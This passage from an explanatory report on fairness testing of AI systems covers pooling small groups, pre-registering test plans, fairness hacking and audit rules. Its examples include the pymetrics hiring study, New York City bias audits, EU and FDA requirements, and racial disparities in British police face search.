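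Pooling alone may add little. Kawano and colleagues tested it on 34 types of benchmark question, with about 27 graded answers per type, and it barely improved on the separate results. Most of the gain came from extra information, such as how often earlier models had answered the same questions correctly. They also had an AI judge score every chatbot response, and corrected its scores using people's ratings of a random sample. In its simplest form, the estimate for a category is the judge's average over all responses plus the average difference between the human and AI scores in the sample. Combining a refined version of this with pooling and details of the conversations cut the average interval in the sparsest categories from 15 points to 7, on a 100-point scale. However, poor predictions can make estimates less accurate. In the benchmark test, the simplest form did worse with a weak model's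 predictions than an estimate that used no predictions.

### When pooling hides a failing group

Pooling assumes that a small group is probably like the others, but the test is meant to find groups that differ. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates lean towards showing less disparity, which could make a system look fairer than it is.

Pooling makes fewer errors for typical groups but more for unusual ones. Suppose the floor is 85% for the group of 25. If the system's true accuracy for the group were 80%, the group's own result would still reach the floor 23% of the time, and the pooled estimate would do so 62% of the time. If the true accuracy were 90%, the group's own result would wrongly fall below the floor 24% of the time, and the pooled estimate only 3% of the time.

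Average accuracy in a simulation is weak evidence that pooling is safe. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) describes simulated school assessments in which heavy pooling had an average error of 6.8 in groups with three or fewer pupils, compared with 19.3 for a more cautious method. These groups were all Native American, Alaska Native or Pacific Islander. Heavy pooling did well because the simulation had placed their true scores near the overall average, but the true scores of real groups might be further from it.

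A tester can check whether a group belongs in the pool by dividing the distance between the group's own result and the average by √(τ² + σ²). For a group at 80% and an average of 90%, this is 10 / 7.8 = 1.3, which is unremarkable. A group result of 60% would give 3.8, a strong sign that the group doesn't belong. Herlihy and colleagues also compare models with and without effects for combinations of traits, to see whether a group does worse than its separate traits would predict. Both checks can miss a real difference in a small group.

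Testers should therefore check whether the pooled analysis would detect a failure in the group. They can replace the group's results with simulated ones at, say, 70% accuracy, rerun the whole analysis many times and count how often it flags the group. If it usually doesn't, the pooled estimate isn't enough to show that the system works for that group. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more data, but where errors can cause serious harm, the system should pass for a group only on the results from that group's own cases.

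### Reporting a group that is too small

As Roy, Girmachew and Chavan point out in *KAISEN* (2026), an audit that finds no disparity looks the same whether there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small to show one. The report should let readers recognise the last of these. For each small group, it should:

- give the group its own row, with the number of people, cases and errors
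- show the group's own result and interval, with any pooled estimate beside it and labelled as such
- state the smallest difference the test had an 80% chance of detecting
- give the verdict as "inconclusive" if the interval includes the pass mark, and leave the group out of any ranking
- describe every serious error, since a dangerous mistake needs investigation even if it is the only one.

If the counts are so small that publishing them could identify someone, the tester can publish a range and give the exact counts to the regulator or buyer. The tester should also include next steps in the report. Adu Bonsu suggests collecting more data, using a pooled estimate in the meantime, or restricting the model's use until someone has tested it further.

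Herlihy and colleagues note that evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into "other". Merging gives a narrower interval, but the combined figure may not describe any of the merged groups. Suppose a system gets 5 of 10 cases right for Pacific Islander patients and 38 of 40 for patients of mixed ancestry. Combined, "other" scores 43 out of 50, or 86%, which meets a minimum of 85% even though the system was wrong for half the Pacific Islander patients. The combined figure also depends on the mix of patients, so it may change from one year to the next even if the system performs the same for each group.

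Merging small groups makes sense when testers have reason to expect the same errors in each, as with two dialects that share the sounds a speech recogniser gets wrong. Testers should decide to merge before seeing the results, and should still report the count and errors for each group.

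## Writing the plan down before the results are seen

After choosing the groups, the measure, the pass mark and the number of cases, the tester records these choices and the planned analysis before anyone sees the results. Statisticians call this pre-specification. Without a record, even an honest tester can drift from one reasonable choice to another until the system passes.

Suppose a clinic tests its speech-to-text tool on 200 patients who use an interpreter, and 24 of the notes contain a serious error. That is 12%, and the limit is 10%, so the tool fails. Any of these changes would reverse the verdict:

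- Count only omitted symptoms, and ignore wrong drugs and doses. That leaves 14 faulty notes, or 7%.
- Merge the group with 300 patients who speak English as a second language, 15 of whom got a faulty note. The combined rate is 39 / 500 = 7.8%.
- Leave out 20 recordings with poor sound, which produced nine of the faulty notes. The rate is then 15 / 180 = 8.3%.
- Drop the 10% limit and require only that the tool do no worse than clinicians, who got 13% of these notes wrong.

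Someone could defend each of these. Poor sound isn't the software's fault, for instance, although patients will still talk in noisy rooms. Three measures, two groupings, three pass marks and two exclusion rules give 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible analyses. If a tool that ought to fail had a 10% chance of passing each one, and the analyses were independent, its chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.9³⁶, or about 98%. The analyses all use the same notes, so they aren't independent and the real chance is lower, but it is still higher than the 10% a reader would assume from seeing only the successful analysis.

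### Evidence on choices made afterwards

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how far such choices can move a result. They trained models on US census data to predict which low-income people under 65 had public health insurance. Their fairness score was the largest gap between racial groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate, so it could range from 0 (no gap) to 1.

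They then changed only how they tested each model. They either compared every racial group separately or compared white people with everyone else. They either kept all groups in the test data or dropped some. They used either the whole test set or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles, San Francisco or citizens only. That makes 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to test the same model.

For 94.5% of the 61,440 models, the best and worst of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. The researchers picked one model whose scores varied by a typical amount. It had a gap of 0.638 when they compared all groups on the full test set. Under another of the 28 tests it got a perfect 0, which a company could publish even though some of this spread is probably noise from tiny groups. The smallest racial category made up about 0.01% of the data, and a rate based on a handful of people can easily be 0 or 1.

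In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) describe how people can do this deliberately, by picking either the measures or the groups that give the result they want. They trained a model on a US survey of medical spending to predict how much care people would use. When they compared Black and white people on 12 fairness measures, eight pointed to bias against Black people and four to bias against white people.

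Choosing groups to get a desired result can hide a gap as well as create one. The model's error rates for Black and white people differed by 6.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.1. The survey had 134 yes-or-no traits, and after a Bonferroni correction for all of them, the interval ran from −0.4 to 13.1, which includes zero. A developer who hoped to find no gap could add a hundred traits that nobody had asked about and apply a standard correction. The plan has to fix the list of groups in advance to prevent both problems.

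A developer can also pick a lucky split of the data. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four kinds of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to shrink the gap between men's and women's rates of positive decisions. They repeated this with ten random splits into training and test data. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20.1 points, compared with 9.0 to 10.6 for the others. On one split, though, its gap was 6.7 points and the others' were 8.4 to 12.8. Anyone who saw only that split would have chosen the worst model as the fairest. This can happen by accident, because a developer who tries only one split can't know that it was lucky.

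These three studies show how easy it is to get a favourable result, but they didn't measure how often developers do it. Psychology has better evidence on the size of the problem. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Studies with plans registered beforehand tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with plans reducing selective reporting, though researchers who register plans may also differ in other ways.

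### What goes into the plan

A plan for a disaggregated evaluation needs twelve items:

- the claim under test, with the exact version and settings of the system
- the uses that the claim covers, and any obvious ones that it doesn't
- the groups, how the tester decides who belongs to each, and which small groups the tester will merge
- the source of the data, and the people it leaves out
- the measure, including what counts as an error and who judges it
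- the pass mark for each group
- the number of cases for each group, and when collection stops
- the exclusions, including what happens to damaged files, refusals and blank outputs
- the analysis, with the formula for the interval, any correction for many comparisons, and a list of the results that will be exploratory
- what follows a failure
- who may change the plan
- a timestamp

The exclusions usually get less thought than they deserve. If a tool produces no note for a patient whose speech it can't process, dropping that patient from the test leaves one of the tool's worst failures out of the results and makes it look better than it is.

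A plan that doesn't specify what happens after a failed test may have no effect on the decision to release the system. Under Microsoft's 2022 standard, for example, a product that missed its targets could still go on sale with an explanation. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes fixed thresholds at each stage of development to determine whether a new version goes ahead or the developer returns to the previous one. Catapang has written a protocol for evaluating the framework but doesn't yet claim that the framework works better than existing approaches.

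A file date on the developer's own computer is weak evidence of when the plan was written. Public registries such as OSF Registries, which holds over 100,000 research plans, provide an independent record of the date. A company that doesn't want to publish its plan can file it with the buyer or a regulator.

A timestamp on a plan doesn't stop someone from trying 36 analyses in private and registering the one that worked. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose what they tried before registering, which discourages lying but still depends on honesty. It is safer to collect the test data after the timestamp, since nobody can have searched through data that did not exist.

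### A completed plan

Here is an invented plan for the speech-to-text tool:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.2, at its default settings, makes a serious error in fewer than 10% of notes for each group with a pass mark. |
| Uses | Drafting notes of routine consultations at six clinics. Telephone consultations and court records are outside the test. |
| Groups | Patients who speak directly and patients who use an interpreter, each divided into under 65 and 65 or over. Age and interpreter bookings come from the appointment system. |
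| Data and known holes | New recordings from 1 February 2027, one per patient, chosen at random within each group. We expect only about 60 patients aged 65 or over with interpreters. Children and people who refuse recording are missing. |
| Measure | The share of notes that omit or change a symptom, drug or dose. Two clinicians compare each note with its recording, and a third settles disagreements. |
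| Pass mark | The upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is below 10%. Patients aged 65 or over with interpreters get no verdict. |
| Sample size | 400 patients per group, except that we take every available patient aged 65 or over with an interpreter. A tool with a true error rate of 6% has an 83% chance of passing for a group of 400. |
| Exclusions | Only files with no audible speech. We replace each with the next patient on the random list. Poor sound stays in, and a missing note counts as a serious error. |
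| Analysis | For each group of 400, 28 or fewer faulty notes is a pass, 29 to 51 is inconclusive, and 52 or more is a fail. Results by sex, language and clinic are exploratory. |
| After a failure | Clinicians write the notes themselves for any group without a pass. A new version needs a new plan and new recordings. We publish the results either way. |
| Changes | The head of patient safety, with the agreement of a patient representative. The developer has no vote. |
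| Timestamp | Lodged with a public registry on 12 January 2027. We have not run version 4.2 on recordings from these clinics. |

The analysis converts the pass mark into a count, so anyone can check the verdict without statistics. With 28 faulty notes out of 400, the interval's upper end is 9.9%, and with 29 it is 10.2%. The same formula shows why there is no verdict for older patients with interpreters. With 60 recordings, the tool could pass only if it made at most one faulty note, and a tool with a true error rate of 6% would pass about 12% of the time.

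### Changing the plan

Tests rarely go exactly as planned. Any amendment to the plan should give the date, the reason, who approved it, and what that person knew about the results at the time. The original plan should stay on record. If nobody had seen any results, the amended plan can still support a confirmatory test. If somebody had, the report should give the verdict under the original plan first and label the new analysis as exploratory.

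Suppose the clinic finds 31 faulty notes among the 400 patients under 65 with interpreters, which is too many for a pass. It then learns that a broken microphone spoiled 40 of the recordings. Without them, 22 of 360 notes are faulty, and the interval's upper end is 9.1%. The microphone may well be the explanation, but the clinic might never have checked its microphones if the tool had passed. The result therefore stays inconclusive until the clinic runs another test. It could have avoided the problem by having someone who couldn't see the results check all the equipment first.

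Testers can also plan for changes. Vaccaro's template allows a pilot stage if researchers write down beforehand how they will respond to each pilot result, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy is above 90%. Some statistical methods let testers add cases without fixing the number in advance, but the plan has to name the method.

Data that suggested a hypothesis can't confirm it. If nine of the 31 faulty notes came from Vietnamese speakers, the clinic has good reason to suspect a problem with interpreted Vietnamese, but those notes aren't a fair test because the clinic picked out that language for its bad result. To test the suspicion, the clinic should write a new plan that names these patients as a group, then make new recordings.

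### Keeping a test set untouched

Developers usually divide their data into training data, validation data for comparing versions of the system, and a test set that they don't use until the end. If they use the test set to choose between versions, it becomes validation data. Suppose ten versions of the tool all have a true error rate of 12% for patients with interpreters. On 200 notes, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the lowest of ten independent results would be about 8.5% on average. If a developer released that version and reported its score, it would seem to meet a limit of 10%.

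Fairness measures are prone to this problem. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) examined methods that add a fairness requirement to a model's training. The models looked fairer on the training data than on new data, particularly when there was little training data. Tuning for fairness on separate validation data may not solve this. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that neural networks tuned this way still gave unfair results on the test set.

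Ideally, someone outside the development team keeps the test set and logs every use of it. All recordings of one person should go into the same part of the data, or the system may do well on a test speaker because it was trained on that voice. After a failed test, the developer can study the errors, but the next version needs new test cases.

Even an untouched test set is evidence only about people and conditions like those in it. Black and colleagues also trained and tested their models in one part of Boston and then tried them in another, where the logistic regression model's gap between men and women rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points.

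### Documents that record tests

Datasheets and model cards, both introduced in the late 2010s, made it normal to publish details of datasets and models. A datasheet describes how people collected a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A model card describes a model's intended uses and its performance, including performance by group. Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind Gender Shades, led the work on datasheets, and Margaret Mitchell led the work on model cards. Both documents help find gaps, but a developer can write either one after seeing the results, and neither requires the developer to set a pass mark in advance.

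*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) gathers published test results into a common format and covers more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, and 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time. The cards show readers what information is missing, but they don't record what the tester promised beforehand. Reuel and colleagues build the cards from material that evaluators have already published, so they leave that record to linked registries.

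*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents, comes closer to a plan. Developers who follow it report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would have falsified their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. The standard doesn't deal with groups of people, but developers could just as well report what would have falsified their conclusions about a group. The clinic could say that 29 or more faulty notes out of 400 would have meant no pass. A developer who can't name such a result probably had no pass mark.

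Vaccaro's template is the only one of these documents whose main purpose is to record commitments before a test. It is for experiments that treat AI models as participants, for example to see whether they show human biases. Researchers have to record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and how they will handle refusals. If they plan to try several models or wordings, they must list and report all of them.

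Vaccaro shows why with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for estimates to lean towards a number one has just seen. Combining nine models, three system prompts, five questions and a few other choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. In some, the models showed a stronger effect than people usually do, while in others they showed no effect or the reverse. A tester who compares how a chatbot treats different groups faces the same choices, so this template is a good supplement to the twelve items above. The tester would still need to add the groups being compared and what will happen if the system fails.

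| Document | Subject | Commitments made before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Not required |
| Model card | A model and its results | Not required |
| Evaluation Cards | Published test results | Left to linked registries |
| STREAM | Tests for chemical and biological misuse | Asks what would falsify the conclusion, and whether the developer registered it |
| Vaccaro's template | Experiments on AI models | Required, including earlier trials |

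### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires a form of pre-specification from providers of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and policing. The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, says that providers must test these systems before putting them on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. They must also consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

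The paragraph on thresholds is weaker than it sounds. It doesn't mention groups, so on its own it could allow a single pass mark for an aggregate score. It also doesn't set any values or require the provider to file the thresholds with anyone outside the company.

According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, test data must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Providers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to fill them. The 2024 version of the article allowed providers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias. The 2026 amendments deleted the paragraph that allowed this, and Article 10 now refers to a new Article 4a.

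Article 13 requires the instructions that come with a system to describe, where appropriate, its performance for the specific people or groups it is meant for. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. These articles give a buyer good grounds to ask for results by group, but "where appropriate" leaves providers some room to refuse.

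None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Commission proposed a delay after consultations found that countries were late in naming the responsible authorities and that technical standards weren't ready. The delay became law in July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, a buyer who wants thresholds set in advance has to put them in the contract.

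In the United States, pre-specification is furthest along in medicine. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices seek authorisation for future updates in advance. Under guidance from December 2024, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, how it will test each one, what results the updated device must reach, and the risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device meets the criteria. Broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, from January 2025, recommends that manufacturers report performance for subgroups of patients. FDA guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers have a strong reason to follow it because the agency decides which devices reach the market.

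Some rules prescribe the measure themselves, as New York City's do for automated hiring tools, and that leaves a tester fewer choices to record.

### Do fixed plans miss surprises?

Testers who follow a plan can still explore, as long as they say which findings they had planned to look for. Vaccaro makes this point in reply to the common objection that a tester with a plan will overlook anything nobody thought to include, and accepts that many important findings about AI models came from unplanned exploration. A surprising result is more convincing when a second, planned test confirms it than when somebody passes it off as a prediction.

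That reply works better for research than for safety. A researcher can wait for the second test, but patients may be harmed in the meantime. The plan should therefore restrict the developer's claims but leave the clinic free to protect patients. If exploratory results suggest that the tool drops allergies from notes of visits held through a Vietnamese interpreter, the clinic should stop using it for those patients immediately and run the confirmatory test afterwards. The clinic should never rely on a favourable exploratory result to extend the tool's use to a group for which it hasn't passed the confirmatory test.

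A plan can also specify the wrong measure. If the clinic had registered word error rate, the tool might have passed while omitting symptoms, and the developer could have cited the plan in response to any complaint. This is less likely if people from the affected groups read the plan before the clinic registers it. When a complaint reveals a harm that the measure doesn't capture, the clinic should publish the complaint together with the passing result and add the missing kind of error to the next plan.

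When a test of an AI model is cheap to run, it is easy to run hundreds of versions and report one, which is a reason to register the test. Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt the benefit of registration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Repeating the test is a good way to check a result only for people with access to the system and the data, which patients in a clinic and witnesses in a court do not have.

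## Repeating the test for each use of the system

A pass applies only to the uses named in the plan. When testers add several uses together, the total can look fair even though the system fails a group in every one of them. Suppose an employer uses one screening tool for two jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job. The tool recommends these numbers:

| | Group A | Group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
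|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 |

The totals match because each group loses in one job exactly what it gains in the other, but someone from group B who wants the warehouse job still has half the chance of a recommendation.

Pooling results across jobs can also produce a gap between groups that neither job has on its own. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, whatever their group. If 90 of 100 people in group A apply for the warehouse job and 10 for the finance job, and group B does the reverse, the tool recommends 74 people from A and 26 from B. B's pooled recommendation rate is then 0.35 times A's.

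### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have long judged hiring procedures by the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get through. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, which dates from federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, a substantial disadvantage for the group. Testers usually also check that the difference is statistically significant, using a z-test:

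z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most-selected group, s₂ is the selection rate of the group being tested, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in those groups, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5% level. For the warehouse job, z is 0.4 / √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.02) = 5.8. With only 10 applicants from each group and the same rates, z would be 1.8, and the test would not flag the job even though the ratio would still be 0.5.

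The rule can also hide a large gap in rejections, as can any comparison of success rates. Recommendation rates of 99% and 80% pass because their ratio is 0.81, but members of the second group are 20 times as likely to be rejected.

### One vendor, 1,746 positions

The best evidence on pooling comes from pymetrics, whose software screens job applicants for many employers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or block the research.

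Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. Positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, so employers were unlikely to look at people the model hadn't recommended. The games are much the same for every job, but a good result depends on which employees the client chose as examples, so a group can do well under one model and badly under another.

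These are the results for the four largest racial groups:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

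The pooled ratios pass easily. Pymetrics' researchers had reported a similar result in 2023, after combining all applications across jobs and employers. But the federal guidelines apply to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for every position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

For Black applicants, 136 of the 772 positions had a ratio below 0.8 and a significant difference. Some of these were probably false alarms, because the researchers had tested hundreds of positions. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms, left 82. Those 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people (nearly 40,000), and 30.7% of Black applicants applied for at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their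 applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the figure was higher, at 29,320, because far more Asian people had applied.

Sorting the positions by occupation still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 limit, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact even after the correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational category where any group's overall ratio fell below the limit.

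About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect it. The researchers did not try to infer it. They expect their totals to be too low because they could not count affected applicants who had not stated their race or examine positions with too few answers. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the 10.6% could be too high or too low because the employers and applicants who supplied the information may differ from the rest.

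The researchers may have missed disparities in positions they didn't flag. If a model recommends 58% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.76, detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 196 applicants from each group. Many positions probably had fewer Black applicants than that.

Other researchers, with funding from pymetrics, had earlier inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true, because a check during training covers the people in the training data, and those who later apply for a particular job may differ from them.

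The study has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without the software, so it doesn't support the claim that such tools "increase racial bias", which appears in the researchers' own summary for a general audience, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*. The researchers also couldn't measure who would have done the jobs well. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

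Testing each job separately can also miss the harm that occurs when the same person is rejected everywhere. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, which probably didn't share a vendor, and found that the rejections were consistent with independent decisions.

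The researchers then had pymetrics run 939 real applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people who applied for a realistic range of jobs needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A vendor should therefore test its system for each job and also track individual applicants' results across jobs.

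### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires tests by group but lets auditors pool data from different uses. Since July 2023, employers can use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions only if it has had an independent audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit gives impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

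Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 audits in 44 published reports. Auditors may combine data from several employers and several kinds of job, so an employer can rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data. For 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify the job. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share results from the same underlying analyses. An applicant to one of these companies can't tell from its report how the tool treats people who apply there.

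When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, which gives no information about the tool.

An audit's measure can also differ from how the employer uses the tool. For tools that score candidates, an audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose half of each group does, so the ratio between the groups' shares is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the highest scorers, who include 20% of group A and 10% of group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.5.

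Despite these weaknesses, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. More ratios could be below 0.8, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all these applicants belonged to whichever group they were examining, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they made the more realistic assumption that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

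The city has done little to enforce the law. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study, they knew of no enforcement action. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones in the same audits. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes. It can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

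Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratios for each position. They point out that the city's worked example appears to pool all the data, so an auditor who followed it could have passed pymetrics.

### The US federal position on disparate impact

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the federal government is now abandoning. The guidelines concern disparate impact. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a neutral-looking employment practice can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification, even if the employer meant no harm.

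A 2025 executive order rejected much of the principle. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, Kalpana Kotagal, objected and pointed to the growing use of AI tools that may have built-in biases.

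On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department's summary of the opinion, an employer would have to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. A person bringing a claim would have to prove that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome, and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

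In October 2026, the White House was reviewing the EEOC's plan to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda, as described in the National Law Review, projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.

None of this repeals Title VII. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warns employers that disparate-impact liability will outlast the guidelines, and Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* notes that the Justice Department's opinion isn't binding. State laws still apply. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

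If anything, the opinion makes job-by-job results more important. Someone who has to connect an unequal outcome to a specific practice can't do so with a ratio pooled across dozens of employers, and an employer can't use that ratio to refute the claim.

### One-to-one checks and one-to-many searches

In hiring, the uses differ because each job has its own model and applicants. In face recognition, the same algorithm can perform two different tasks. A one-to-one check compares a face with a single stored photograph, for example when an employee shows a badge at a door. A one-to-many search compares a face with every photograph in a gallery, for example when police try to identify a suspect.

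A search gives the algorithm many more chances to make a false match. If f is the false match rate for one comparison and N is the number of photographs, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N.

An older result from NIST, which Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites, shows how much this can matter. The table gives the false match rates and what they would imply for a search of 1,000 photographs:

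| | White men | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 0.01% | 0.025% | 0.1% |
| Search of 1,000 photographs | 9.5% | 22% | 63% |

The association, a trade body, stresses that all these error rates are at or below a tenth of one percent. That is a fair point for a door check, where a stranger with someone else's badge would get through at most once in 1,000 attempts. But in the search, the difference in error rates between white men and Black women grows from 0.09 percentage points to more than 50. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent and that everyone in the gallery belongs to the same group as the person in the picture. Operators of large databases would also set a stricter threshold. Still, because gallery size affects the error rate, a good result for one-to-one checks doesn't show that a search will work well.

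The risk of a false match also depends on who is in the gallery. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches occur mainly because faces are similar, even when the photographs are excellent. NIST therefore compares portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. A person whose group supplies many of the gallery's photographs has more lookalikes there, and so a higher risk of a false match.

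For searches, NIST separately reports false positives ("false alarms") and false negatives ("misses") by sex and region of birth. It uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, which is of limited use to a British police force that wants to know how well an algorithm works for Black people born in Britain.

### The British police database

British police make about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, using pictures from sources such as security cameras, phones and doorbells. In December 2025 the Home Office published a summary of how the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had tested the search algorithm. The Home Office admitted in the summary that the algorithm was more likely to return wrong results for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but it gave no error rates by ethnicity.

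The laboratory's report did give error rates for each group, as Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. In 10,000 searches per group for people who aren't in the database, the system would wrongly suggest someone about 4 times for white people, 400 times for Asian people and 550 times for Black people. Wilding and Boffey report that at certain settings, the false positive rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women.

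These rates apply at a low threshold, and the differences between groups depend on the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* describes significant differences by sex, skin colour and age at a threshold of 0.8. The differences shrank when police chiefs briefly raised the threshold in 2024.

The Home Office points out that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every match before police act on it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned because of a false match. The laboratory's rates describe only the algorithm, so to find out whether the human checks work, a tester would have to give operators a mixture of right and wrong matches and measure, for each group, how many wrong ones they accept.

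Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

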